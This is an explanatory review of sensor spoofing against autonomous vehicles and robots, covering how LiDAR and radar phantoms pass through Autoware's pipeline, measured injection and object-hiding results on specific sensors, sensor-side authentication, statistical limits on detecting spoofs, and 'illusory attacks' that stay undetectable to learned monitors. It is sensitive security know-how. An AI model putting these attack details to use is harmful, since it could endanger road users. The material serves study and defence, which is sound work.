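# Spoofed and genuine sensor returns: what learned navigation policies can tell apart, and how injected objects are detected

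## How vehicles detect obstacles and decide what to do about them

Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and many drones detect obstacles using some mix of cameras, radar (which uses radio waves) and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light). Software then uses the measurements to control steering, speed and braking. Sensor spoofing is deliberate interference with those measurements from outside the vehicle. An adversary who spoofs a LiDAR can make it register a surface where there is only air. If the software accepts that surface as an object, the vehicle perceives a phantom, which is an obstacle that isn't there. A phantom might make a car brake hard on an empty road or a small robot swerve into something real.

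Whether a vehicle can tell a phantom from a real obstacle depends partly on what the sensor records and partly on the software that processes the data. More and more of that software is a learned policy, a neural network that has learned from training how to turn observations into driving actions, rather than following a programmer's rules.

### What the sensors measure

A LiDAR fires a short infrared pulse in a known direction and times the echo. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) gives the distance as R = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light and τ is the round-trip time, which is halved because the light travels out and back. Light covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds puts a surface at 30 metres. If the echo arrived 100 nanoseconds later, the surface would appear at 45 metres. Each distance measurement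 is called a return. The sensor sweeps its beam across the scene and combines each distance with the beam's direction to build a point cloud, the set of 3D points from one scan.

The receiver uses a crude test to recognise an echo. A photodetector converts incoming light into a voltage, a comparator checks the voltage against a fixed threshold, and a timing circuit records when the voltage crosses it. Sunlight also makes the voltage fluctuate, so engineers set the threshold well above the noise. In Guo's analysis, it is five times the noise's standard deviation, and background light then trips the circuit in fewer than three of every ten million comparisons. One measurement involves about 400 comparisons over four microseconds, long enough for an echo to return from 600 metres. Even when an echo is so weak that it crosses the threshold only half the time, the laser causes 99.977 per cent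 of the crossings.

The calculation behind that number accounts for only two sources of light, the sensor's own echo and the sun. A pulse from another laser that arrives during the listening window can cross the detection threshold just as an echo would. Guo notes that pulsed LiDARs, currently the most popular kind, are susceptible to interference from other devices. Spoofing is possible because the circuit outputs only a time, which is converted to a distance, and the distance doesn't identify what sent the light. Some receivers also digitise the height and shape of the pulse, which preserves more evidence, but they cost more and produce far more data. Guo describes the simple timing circuit as the industry's mainstream choice.

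Radar works on a related principle with radio waves. A typical automotive-type unit transmits a wave of changing frequency and measures a target's range, angle, and radial speed, which is how fast it approaches or recedes, as described in *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation* (2026). Rain and fog affect radar much less than they affect the other sensors. However, its resolution is lower, so it captures an object's shape poorly, according to the review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025).

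Cameras capture colour, texture and fine detail but don't measure distance directly. A pair of cameras can recover distance from how far an object shifts between the two images. With a single camera, a network has to estimate distance from what it learned in training, so a phantom object only has to look real to fool it. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that such estimates "may fail silently" on objects unlike the training data.

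### One obstacle, from returns to brakes

Most research on spoofing assumes a conventional modular system, in which separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of sensor attacks, found this arrangement in cars, ground robots and drones. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) describes the same sequence in Autoware and Apollo, the two prominent open-source systems for fully automated driving. Autoware's public documentation is detailed enough to trace how the system handles a single obstacle, such as a stationary car in the lane ahead.

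The stopped car first appears as a patch of returns in the point cloud. Software removes the road surface and keeps the remaining points as obstacle points, which Autoware's *Perception* defines as "The points that are not ground." Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes several programs that then process the points in parallel. An object detector, by default a trained network called CenterPoint, finds shapes that resemble vehicles or pedestrians, gives each a box, a class and a score, and keeps boxes that score at least 0.35. A clustering program groups neighbouring points without recognising what they are, which catches objects that the detector handles badly. A third program fills in an occupancy grid, a map of the surroundings divided into cells, each with a probability that it holds an obstacle. Cells that the sensors cannot see stay marked as unknown.

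Detections vary from one scan to the next, so a tracker links them over time. It gives the stopped car an identity, estimates its velocity, and publishes an updated list of tracked objects ten times a second. If one detector briefly loses the car, the tracker keeps it on the list. A prediction program then uses the lanes on the map to project where each tracked object will go.

The planning stage receives the predicted objects, the grid and the raw obstacle points. When a stationary obstacle is near the intended path, Autoware inserts a stop point into the trajectory at a set distance before the obstacle. If perception stops reporting the obstacle, the planner keeps it on its list briefly in case the detection has dropped out momentarily. If stopping would require harder braking than the planner is designed for, the planner cancels the stop and leaves that case to a separate emergency module.

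The emergency module is worth a closer look because so little stands between the returns and the brakes. Autoware's *Autonomous Emergency Braking (AEB)* describes a program that can work straight from the point cloud, with no object detector in between. It discards stray points and accepts a cluster as a possible obstacle if the cluster has at least ten points, neighbours within 15 centimetres of each other, and at least one point more than 10 centimetres high. It then compares the distance to the nearest point in the vehicle's path with a stopping distance, which for a stationary obstacle is

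d = v·t + v²/(2a) + offset

where v is the vehicle's speed, t its response time and a its deceleration. With the default values (one second, 3 metres per second squared, and an offset of 2 metres) a vehicle at 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres an hour, needs 10 + 16.7 + 2 = 28.7 metres. The module looks only about a second and a half ahead, some 15 metres at that speed. A stationary cluster that turns up in the path is therefore normally inside the stopping distance already, and the module signals an emergency stop.

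Ten points is not many. Autoware's developers provide two settings to avoid what they call "ghost brake" from false points, and they warn in the documentation that tuning the module to prevent more collisions may also increase unnecessary activations. But the filters along this chain deal with road surface, raindrops and scattered noise, and a compact group of spoofed returns at bumper height resembles none of those.

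Later stages can still weaken or strengthen a phantom. According to rules that Zhang and colleagues drew from the literature, a false detection must persist over several scans to corrupt the tracker, and conflicting camera data may suppress it. Once the tracker accepts the phantom, however, it fills the gaps between intermittent detections and makes the phantom continuous. The prediction stage can then forecast a collision with a moving phantom at a moderate distance, and the planner brakes hard even though the phantom has not appeared at close range.

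### Systems that learn to drive

In a modular system, an engineer can open the list of tracked objects and find the phantom on it. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) defines end-to-end driving as training one policy that translates sensor inputs directly into control commands. Engineers struggle to trace such a policy's bad decisions to their source, but it has no hand-made interfaces that discard useful context between modules or pass one module's mistake to the next as fact. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) gives Tesla's driver-assistance software as the leading commercial example. Since version 12, released in 2024, a single network has covered everything from camera images to the vehicle's controls.

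They also describe the usual two stages of training. In imitation learning, the network learns from recordings of human driving to predict what the driver did. In reinforcement learning, it acts, often in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. Training then adjusts the network so that it receives more reward. The second stage matters for rare and dangerous situations, because the recordings contain few of them.

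The two designs are no longer clearly separate. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls "end-to-end" an overloaded term because many such systems keep substantial internal structure and train it around the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large driving model whose perception component fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data and still outputs explicit objects. Waymo (2026) also describes a separate onboard system that monitors every trajectory the main one proposes. Autoware 2.0.0 offers a learned planner too, but the rule-based one remains the default, according to Autoware's *Architecture roadmap*. The learned planner takes the tracked objects as input, as Autoware explains, so a phantom that reaches the tracker also reaches the learned planner.

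Small robots are the simplest examples of learned control. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot measuring 32 by 24 centimetres to reach a goal without hitting anything.

The *observation* is everything the policy receives at one step, here 1,200 LiDAR distances across a 270-degree arc, the direction and distance of the goal, the robot's velocity and its previous command. The basic version of the policy takes the last three observations together as input. The *action* is the policy's output, which consists of a forward, a sideways and a turning velocity. In the simulator, the policy updates these every tenth of a second, and the top forward speed is 3 metres per second.

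The *reward* is the score for each step. Moving closer to the goal raises it, reaching the goal raises it more, and a collision lowers it. Jerky commands incur a small penalty, as does any moment when the shortest LiDAR distance is below a safety threshold. Training increases the expected total of future rewards, with each further step into the future counting for one per cent less. The policy takes in distances and outputs velocities, and it never has to state that an obstacle exists. The simulator computes the distances from the walls and obstacles on its map, so a short distance during training corresponds to something solid.

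How well a policy navigates depends heavily on its *training distribution*, the range of situations it is trained on. A policy that Jestel and colleagues trained only on open maps with scattered obstacles succeeded on 99.5 per cent of new maps of that kind but on only 3.3 per cent of mazes. It crashed in nearly all the other mazes. Training on four kinds of map together raised success in mazes to 76.7 per cent.

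Unfamiliar sensor readings can do similar damage. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot with clean LiDAR readings, then added random errors of up to five metres in part of the map. In one set of 100 runs per condition, successes fell from 79 to 26. In half of the noisy runs, the robot hesitated until time ran out, without crashing or reaching its goal. The researchers think this was probably because the readings were unlike any in its training. A well-made phantom differs from random noise, however, because it can look like a familiar box.

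The robot policy in *EIDA* (2026) receives a LiDAR scan condensed to 30 values, each the shortest distance within one sector. If a single false return survives earlier filtering and is shorter than the genuine returns in its sector, it sets the value for the whole sector.

### Counting a spoofing check's mistakes

A spoofing check is any test that flags returns or objects as probably false. A false alarm occurs when the check flags something genuine, and a missed spoof occurs when it accepts a spoofed return or a phantom as genuine.

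Most checks compute a score and flag every object that scores at or above a decision threshold. Suppose a check examines 10,000 perceived objects, of which 100 are phantoms, and gives each a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Phantoms flagged | Missed spoofs | False alarms | Genuine objects passed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 9,880 | 75% | 60% |
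| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 9,820 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 210 | 9,690 | 30% | 90% |

Precision is the share of flagged objects that are phantoms, which is 60 out of 80 at a threshold of 0.9. Recall is the share of all phantoms that the check flags, which is 60 out of 100 at the same threshold. At a lower threshold, the check flags more phantoms but also more real objects. Which row is best depends on whether it is worse for the vehicle to brake for a phantom or to disregard a real obstacle.

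Precision and recall are also used to evaluate object detectors, but a detector is meant to find real objects, whereas a spoofing check is meant to find phantoms. A detector's precision is the share of its detections that correspond to something real. A phantom that the detector accepts lowers that precision, and if the spoofing check then misses the phantom, the check's recall falls too.

Precision also depends on how common phantoms are. With only 10 phantoms among the same 9,900 genuine objects, the check at a threshold of 0.5 would still catch nine in ten and raise 210 false alarms, but its precision would drop from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent.

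## What counts as a spoofed return, and which ones can be produced

A spoofed return is one that an adversary causes, making the sensor report a surface where there is none. A ghost in the point cloud that nobody caused is a sensor error, and a real object that somebody puts on the road to cause trouble produces genuine returns. *Illusion and Dazzle* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2017) likewise does not count setting off a smoke detector with real smoke as spoofing, because the detector has measured the world correctly.

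### Where the error enters

A false obstacle can start with a false measurement, a false location or a false interpretation. The measurement is false if the sensor timed a signal other than its own pulse reflected from a surface. The location is false if nothing is at the reported place. The interpretation is false if the software is wrong about what is there, which can happen even when the measurement and location are right.

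| Case | First thing that is false | Spoofed return? |
|---|---|---|
| Laser pulse injected from outside | Measurement | Yes |
| Sensor's own pulse, sent back late | Measurement | Yes |
| Electromagnetic interference that adds points | Measurement | Yes |
| Forged radar wave | Measurement | Yes |
| Mirror | Location | Yes, if an adversary placed it |
| Image projected onto a road or wall | Interpretation | No |
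| Cardboard box placed to mislead | Interpretation | No |
| Rain, steam or smoke | Interpretation | No |

When an adversary captures a sensor's pulse and sends back a late copy, only the delay is false. Electromagnetic interference can create false returns without any light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) aimed radio-frequency signals at LiDARs and induced voltages in the receiving circuit, which the sensor timed as if they were echoes. A milder form of the attack shifted genuine points by up to 10 centimetres, which distorts a real object rather than creating a phantom.

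An adversary can forge radar waves in much the same way. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues list false objects, displaced objects and false angles among the results. They also list passive tags made of engineered materials, which transmit nothing of their own but can make a radar report false objects. These returns count as spoofed because the reported object isn't there, even though the tag is.

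A mirror returns the sensor's own pulse along a bent path, with the correct flight time for that path. A projected picture of a pedestrian creates a phantom without a spoofed return, because the camera records real light from a real surface and the network misclassifies the image as a pedestrian.

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Lou, Zhu and colleagues placed two pieces of cardboard around a parked car. The LiDAR measured the cardboard correctly, but the extra returns disturbed the detector's estimate of the parked car. The prediction program then forecast that the car would move into the test vehicle's path, so the test vehicle's planner ordered a sudden stop. In tests on recorded driving data, the researchers reported a collision rate of up to 63 per cent. A spoofing check that flagged the cardboard would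 be raising a false alarm, because the returns came from a real object.

Some defences deliberately delete returns from real objects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, study objects that an adversary places around a parked vehicle to hide it from the detector. Their defence deletes the returns from those objects, which may let the detector find the vehicle again. But the objects are solid, and a planner that never receives their returns could treat the space they occupy as free.

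Rain and steam reflect part of the pulse, so there is something at the measured distance, but a car doesn't need to brake for it. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* introduces LiDAR scans of real water mist and smoke. Simulated clouds based on those scans made detectors recognise vehicles less often. Releasing mist on purpose isn't spoofing either, by the smoke-detector argument.

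The definition also assumes that the adversary is outside the sensor. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malicious software that runs inside a LiDAR and is activated by an external signal. Software that writes false points directly into the sensor's output can create a phantom without any return, and a check that runs inside the infected sensor offers little protection.

### From ten points to a car-sized phantom

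In 2015, researchers made one LiDAR register a wall of false points, but only farther away than their spoofing device. That limited the threat, since the device was the nearest obstacle. Two years later, Shin and colleagues placed points between the device and the sensor, a rotating 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16. They produced at most ten points at a time, covering two degrees. At 55 metres, that is about 1.9 metres, almost the width of a car. They argued that even this could force an emergency stop, although they didn't run the points through an object detector.

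Later equipment injected far more points. *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) reports up to 4,200 injected points and successful attacks on two commercial LiDARs and three detectors. Some of these attacks created objects and others hid them.

Nearly all of this work used the VLP-16, and nobody knew how far the results applied to other sensors. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, studied nine LiDARs, three of an older generation and six newer ones. Using a spoofer with better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, across more than 80 degrees, and drew recognisable cars, people and letters. A believable car close in front needs roughly 2,000 points across 15 degrees. Earlier spoofers had managed fewer than 200 points across less than 8 degrees, so attackers had to find odd patterns that happened to fool a particular detector. On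 the VLP-16, attackers can now inject a phantom shaped like a car, which makes defences that look for unusually sparse phantoms much weaker.

Individual spoofed points missed their intended distance by about 10 centimetres, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres from scan to scan.

The results for injection differed greatly between sensors:

| LiDAR | Relevant feature | False points injected | Could the researchers choose the shape? |
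|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | Yes |
| VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | No |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | No |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | No |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | No |

The number of false points doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a spoofing attack is. The Horizon recorded almost three times as many false points as the VLP-16, but they were scattered at random and didn't form an object of the attacker's choosing. On the VLP-32c, false points always came in pairs at the same distance. The OS1-32 recorded 28 false points, but the researchers had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength, so this result doesn't show that it resists spoofing.

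Interference through the electronics can add even more points. Jin and colleagues report injecting over 16,000 points into a VLP-16, which they say is five times the best laser result at the same rotation speed. The margin is smaller when compared with the 6,523 points Sato and colleagues injected, though the two teams may have run the sensor at different speeds.

Some newer work still assumes the weakness of the older VLP-16 sensor. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for LiDAR perception under attack, models a roadside device that fires in step with the scan and injects thousands of points per frame. Measurements support that assumption for the VLP-16 but not for newer sensors, at least for phantoms of a chosen shape.

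Injected points can also do damage without creating a phantom. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used them to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position, which it calculates by matching successive scans. The attack worked in urban and indoor surroundings where earlier versions of it often failed. The team also built a check that detected the attack using motion sensors inside the vehicle.

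### Authentication at the sensor

An adversary who wants a phantom to appear closer than the spoofing device has to predict when the LiDAR will fire, because a device that waits for the pulse to arrive can only add delay, which makes the phantom appear farther away. Randomising the pulse timing makes that prediction unreliable. If the sensor fires 10 nanoseconds away from the expected moment, the false point appears 1.5 metres from its intended position, and each point in the phantom is off by a different amount.

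Manufacturers introduced the feature to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, and its strength varies widely between models. Sato and colleagues used measured firing times to calculate errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres for the Helios and a maximum error of 191 metres for the Leddar Pixell.

To test whether scattered points still fool a detector, researchers simulated a false car up to 14 metres ahead and gave it to five trained detectors. The detectors accepted it in 80 to 100 per cent of cases when the timing was predictable. The rate fell to between 16 and 34 per cent when averaged over the five levels of random timing they had measured.

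These averages hide large differences between versions of one detector, PointPillars. A version trained on the nuScenes driving dataset detected every phantom at every level of randomness, while the version in Apollo detected 10 per cent on average. More randomness didn't always help, either. A version trained on another dataset, KITTI, detected 2 per cent of phantoms at the Helios's level and 60 per cent at the Pixell's higher level. The simulation counted any detected object that overlapped the intended spot, so widely scattered points may have resembled something there by chance. Sato and colleagues still recommend random timing above the other features, because it doesn't reduce range and poses no risk to eyes.

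Pulse fingerprinting gives each measurement a recognisable signature. The XT32 sends two pulses per measurement and apparently rejects echoes with the wrong interval between them. A random stream of pulses occasionally has the right interval by chance, which explains the 113 points in the table. That is few, but detectors also have to recognise real cars from few points. When the researchers thinned a simulated phantom to 100 points, detectors accepted it only 3 per cent less often on average, but thinning it to ten points reduced acceptance substantially.

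A more elaborate code would let fewer false points through, but eye safety limits the total laser power. Dividing that power among N pulses reduces the sensor's range by a factor of roughly √N, so using four pulses per measurement would cut the range by about half.

In physical challenge-response, the sensor stops transmitting at unpredictable moments and listens, so any pulse that arrives then must have come from somewhere else. Shoukry and colleagues proposed the best-known scheme of this kind, PyCRA, in 2015. The method should expose spoofers that fire on a predicted schedule and those that flood the receiver continuously. It would also react to another car's LiDAR, so it needs some way to tell interference from an attack. Detecting a flood of false pulses also doesn't recover the real echoes they masked.

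A relay gets around much of this. It retransmits only what it receives, so it stops transmitting when the sensor does, and it copies the pulse's fingerprint along with the pulse. Shin and colleagues likewise pointed out that randomised waveforms in general prevent phantoms nearer than the spoofing device, but not phantoms farther away. Mirrors, cardboard and steam also pass all three kinds of authentication, because they return the sensor's own pulse.

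Random timing and pulse encoding also leave LiDARs open to interference inside their electronics. Jin and colleagues tested five LiDARs, four of which had random timing, and three of those four also encoded their pulses. They made points disappear on all five, completely on two models and partly on the other three. One method worked on the VLP-16 without acting on the echoes. It made the internal temperature reading swing between about −200 and 150 degrees Celsius, and the sensor's fault protection apparently treated the sensor's own points as invalid. To add points in a chosen shape, however, Jin and colleagues had to synchronise their signal with the scan, so random timing should make that harder.

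### Hiding real objects

Hiding a real car is easier for an attacker than creating a phantom one, because the attacker only has to break up an existing shape instead of maintaining a false one. Sato and colleagues did this by flooding the receiver with pulses, which made genuine points jump to random distances. The attack doesn't have to be synchronised with the sensor, so it works even when the sensor's timing is random. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector failed to detect five real cars for more than ten seconds.

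Fingerprinting at first looked like a strong defence against removal. In simulated drives at 40 kilometres an hour, a car using Apollo's software never crashed with the XT32, which has fingerprinting. With the Helios or either of the two older LiDARs in the test, it hit the hidden vehicle in all ten trials when the attack began at least 18 metres away.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues overcame that advantage in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, by using partial knowledge of the scan to improve the attack. They removed 96 per cent of the points in the targeted area on the XT32 and all of them on another fingerprinted LiDAR, the Hesai AT128. A real car 12 metres from the XT32 went undetected in 98 per cent of scans over 15 seconds.

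The same team then tested removal on a moving car, from up to 110 metres away. At 60 kilometres an hour, a pedestrian stayed hidden from a Livox Horizon at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, roughly the braking distance at that speed. With the AT128, the attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres. It succeeded half the time between 20 and 30 metres, but this is little evidence that it worked there, because the detector missed the pedestrian in about half the scans at that distance without an attack.

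Sources differ somewhat on how visible such an attack is. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes the false points as "statistically indistinguishable from legitimate returns" in the point cloud alone. The nine-LiDAR study suggests looking for the salt-and-pepper noise the attack leaves across a region, which rarely occurs otherwise. Both can be true, since a single point may look normal while a whole region does not. Detecting the noise still wouldn't show the vehicle what the noise hides.

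### Close phantoms and distant ones

Whether an injected phantom makes a car brake depends on more than the sensor. Zhang and colleagues organise their survey of 121 papers around System Error Propagation Graphs. Each node is an attack, an error inside the vehicle or a physical consequence such as braking, and each link is labelled with the condition under which one node leads to the next. The survey also gives nodes rough ratings for properties such as how precisely the adversary controls an error and how reliably the error persists. Two experts drew each graph independently and then resolved their differences.

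Zhang and colleagues' graph has two routes from a phantom car ahead to hard braking. The direct route needs a phantom close to the vehicle, which is difficult to produce because a closer car fills more of the LiDAR's view. A car 1.8 metres wide fills about 5 degrees at 20 metres but about 20 degrees at 5 metres, and the adversary has to supply dense, well-placed points across that whole angle. Zhang and colleagues judge phantoms closer than 5 metres difficult to produce against modern sensors and robust detectors.

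In road tests, Sato and colleagues injected a fake wall at a fixed place ahead of a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour with the older VLP-32c lidar. At 20 to 30 metres, the wall averaged 1,016 points across 10.4 degrees, or about 4.5 metres at the middle of that range. Within 10 metres, it shrank to 410 points across 4.7 degrees, or about 40 centimetres at a distance of 5 metres.

The other route, through tracking and prediction, avoids that difficulty because it needs only a moving phantom at a medium distance. Under the graph's rules, the phantom can appear in fewer than 90 per cent of scans, because the tracker keeps tracking it when it is missing from a scan.

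Zhang and colleagues derived this route from earlier findings and did not test it, as their own experiments covered three other attacks. The 35-centimetre shifts that Sato and colleagues measured could be an obstacle. If the shifts are independent, the phantom typically jumps by about half a metre between scans. At ten scans a second, that amounts to a speed error of about 5 metres per second before the tracker smooths it. Data from a second sensor could also contradict the phantom. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had evaluated only four against systems that combine sensors.

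A stationary phantom can stop a slow car without relying on prediction. In a closed-loop test, where the software's decisions controlled the real vehicle, Sato and colleagues injected a wall in front of a small automated vehicle travelling at 15 kilometres an hour. The vehicle stopped and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The conditions favoured the adversary, since the LiDAR had a predictable scan and the software, an older version of Autoware, grouped nearby points into obstacles without having to recognise them. The stopping-distance formula in Autoware's current emergency module gives about 9 metres at that speed, so the vehicle can stop without the wall having to be convincing at close range.

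## When no test can separate spoofed returns from genuine ones

Sato and colleagues' small vehicle stopped for an injected wall and stayed there until the attack ended. A better policy or spoofing check might have detected that the wall was false, but only if the false returns differed from those of a real wall. Statistical theory shows that the size of this difference limits how well any check can do.

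### Identical histories

A policy bases each action on its history, meaning the observations it has received and the actions it has taken so far. A spoofing check uses all or part of the same history. The output of each is therefore a function of the history, perhaps with some randomness of its own.

Suppose an attack produces every possible history with the same probability as genuine sensing does. Any function of the history is then equally likely to give any particular output in either case. A check that flags 1 per cent of genuine histories also flags 1 per cent of spoofed ones, which is no better than flagging 1 per cent of histories at random. Training doesn't help, because it only selects which function to apply, and a larger network only adds to the functions available. Labelled examples of attacks wouldn't help either, because each of those histories would be just as likely to occur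 without an attack.

The observation history also gives no reason to revise an earlier estimate of how likely an attack is. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the observations are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the observations' probability under attack to their probability without one. Here that ratio is 1, so if the earlier estimate was that one obstacle in 10,000 is a phantom, it remains one in 10,000.

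To pass as genuine, an injected car must produce the returns that a real car in the same place would, and keep doing so as the vehicle under attack brakes or steers. Over many trips, it must also appear about as often as a real car would. If a real car blocks a certain lane on one trip in a thousand, a phantom that blocks it on every trip becomes suspicious, even if each appearance is perfect.

### How much a small difference is worth

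Perfect imitation is an extreme case. Hypothesis testing, the part of statistics that deals with choosing between two explanations of the same data, covers the rest. Write P(h) for the probability of a history h when sensing is genuine, and Q(h) for its probability under attack. The total variation distance, or TV, is

TV = ½ Σ |P(h) − Q(h)|

where the sum runs over all possible histories. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no history in common.

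TV is also the largest gap that any check can achieve between the share of attacks it flags and the share of genuine histories it flags. A check reaches that gap by flagging exactly those histories that are more probable under attack. No other check can exceed it, so

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV

Suppose TV is 0.1 and the check flags 1 per cent of genuine histories. Its miss rate is then at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.89, so it catches at most 11 per cent of attacks.

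The bound is more useful for ruling checks out than for building them. If the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and spoofed returns is small, no check can reliably tell them apart. If TV is large, a good check exists, but finding the best one requires knowing Q, the distribution of spoofed returns, and a defender seldom knows what the attacker will do.

TV is awkward to calculate for long histories, so much of the literature works with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead:

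KL = Σ Q(h) log(Q(h)/P(h))

KL is the average, over attacked histories, of the logarithm of a history's probability with the attack divided by its probability without it. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) uses KL to bound TV with the inequality TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)). For example, if KL is 0.01, TV is less than 0.1.

KL has the advantage that independent pieces of evidence add up. If each scan contributes an amount d, then n scans contribute nd. As an invented example, take a LiDAR that makes one measurement per scan of a surface whose true distance the check knows. Genuine measurements scatter around that distance with a standard deviation of 4 centimetres. Spoofed ones scatter in the same way but average 1 centimetre too far. For two normal distributions that differ only in their average, KL is the squared shift divided by twice the variance,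 here 1/32 or about 0.03 per scan. The best test simply averages the distances. At ten scans a second and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it performs as follows:

| Scans | Time | TV | Upper limit on attacks caught | Attacks the best test catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 0.10 | 11% | 2% |
| 10 | 1 s | 0.31 | 32% | 6% |
| 100 | 10 s | 0.79 | 80% | 57% |
| 300 | 30 s | 0.97 | 98% | 98% |

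An error that is almost undetectable in one scan is therefore fairly easy to detect after half a minute. But a phantom may need a second or less to trigger the brakes, and by then the best test catches 6 per cent of attacks. The example also assumes that errors are independent from scan to scan. If the sensor has a fixed calibration error of about a centimetre, genuine returns will also average a centimetre off, and waiting longer will help little.

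For long sequences, *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) relies on the Chernoff–Stein lemma. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the best test's miss rate eventually falls exponentially as observations accumulate, and the KL divergence determines how fast. A good enough check will eventually catch an attack that leaves the same small trace in every scan. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) therefore criticises an earlier definition of stealth for allowing the total KL divergence to grow steadily. To stay hidden, an attacker has to keep the total small however long the attack lasts.

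### Illusory attacks

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, made undetectability part of the attacker's objective. The adversary replaces the observations of a trained agent, the victim. A perfect illusory attack misrepresents the true state but leaves the distribution of the victim's whole history exactly as it would be without an attack. An ε-illusory attack allows the KL divergence between the distributions with and without the attack to be as large as a chosen limit, ε. The adversary does as much damage as it can within that limit.

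A two-state example shows what undetectability costs the adversary. The victim is in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and has to choose the action that fits the state. The right action earns 2 in A and ½ in B, and a wrong action earns nothing. (The returns that Franzmeyer and colleagues report imply these rewards, if wrong actions pay zero.) Without an attack, the victim always chooses correctly, and its average return is

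1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × ½ = 1

An adversary who always shows the opposite state reduces the return to 0, but the victim then observes A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. The total variation distance is 1/3 for a single round, so a few dozen rounds would expose the attack.

To remain undetectable, the adversary has to show A exactly one-third of the time. The most damaging way to do so is this:

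| True state | State shown | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | B | 1/3 | ½ |

The average return is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The adversary can't reduce it to zero, because B is the more common state and has to appear truthfully some of the time.

A victim that knew about the attack could reverse its choices. Whenever it observed A, the true state would be B, and it would earn ½. Whenever it observed B, it would earn 2 with probability ½. Its average return would be 1/3 × ½ + 1/3 × 2 = 5/6. Without an attack, the same rule would earn nothing. The best response to an observation depends on whether an attack is under way, and the observations contain no information about that.

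The example works only if the victim never observes its reward, since a long run of zero rewards would reveal the attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that agents receive no reward signal after training, which is standard in this literature. A robot that can detect a collision, or that it has driven through an "obstacle", has additional evidence.

Perfect illusory attacks are also impossible in some environments. The researchers prove this with a small maze where moving up and then right reaches the goal from either starting point. A victim that always makes those moves ignores its observations, so false ones can't mislead it.

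Franzmeyer and colleagues experimented on four standard simulated control tasks. CartPole and Pendulum involve balancing a pole, while HalfCheetah and Hopper involve moving a jointed body forwards. The perfect attack relies on the symmetry of each task's starting positions. The adversary first shows the victim a mirror image of the true position, then simulates how the mirrored system would respond to each of the victim's actions. In CartPole, the victim sees a balanced pole while the real one falls over.

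The ε-illusory attack has to be learned. In the version that Franzmeyer and colleagues published in 2024, an adversary network trains for four million steps against a victim whose policy stays fixed. The adversary is rewarded when the victim loses reward and penalized when an observation differs from what the simulator predicts from the previous observation and action. Dual ascent adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, raising it when the average prediction error over the last 50 steps exceeds a set limit and lowering it when the error is below that limit. This average is used in place of the KL divergence, which would be much harder to compute.

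The automated detector in these experiments was a learned model of how observations normally follow one another, and it flagged about 3 per cent of attack-free episodes. Each cell below gives the share of episodes flagged, followed by the victim's average reward. SA-MDP is an earlier type of attack that limits the size of each change to the observations but doesn't keep the observations consistent over time.

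| Task | No attack | SA-MDP | ε-illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3.2%; −189 | 100%; −1,387 | 3.6%; −980 | 3.0%; −1,205 |
| CartPole | 3.2%; 500 | 100%; 9 | 3.7%; 11 | 3.1%; 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1%; 2,595 | 100%; −1,644 | 0%; −241 | 2.9%; 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8%; 958 | 95.6%; −762 | 1.6%; −261 | 3.1%; 679 |

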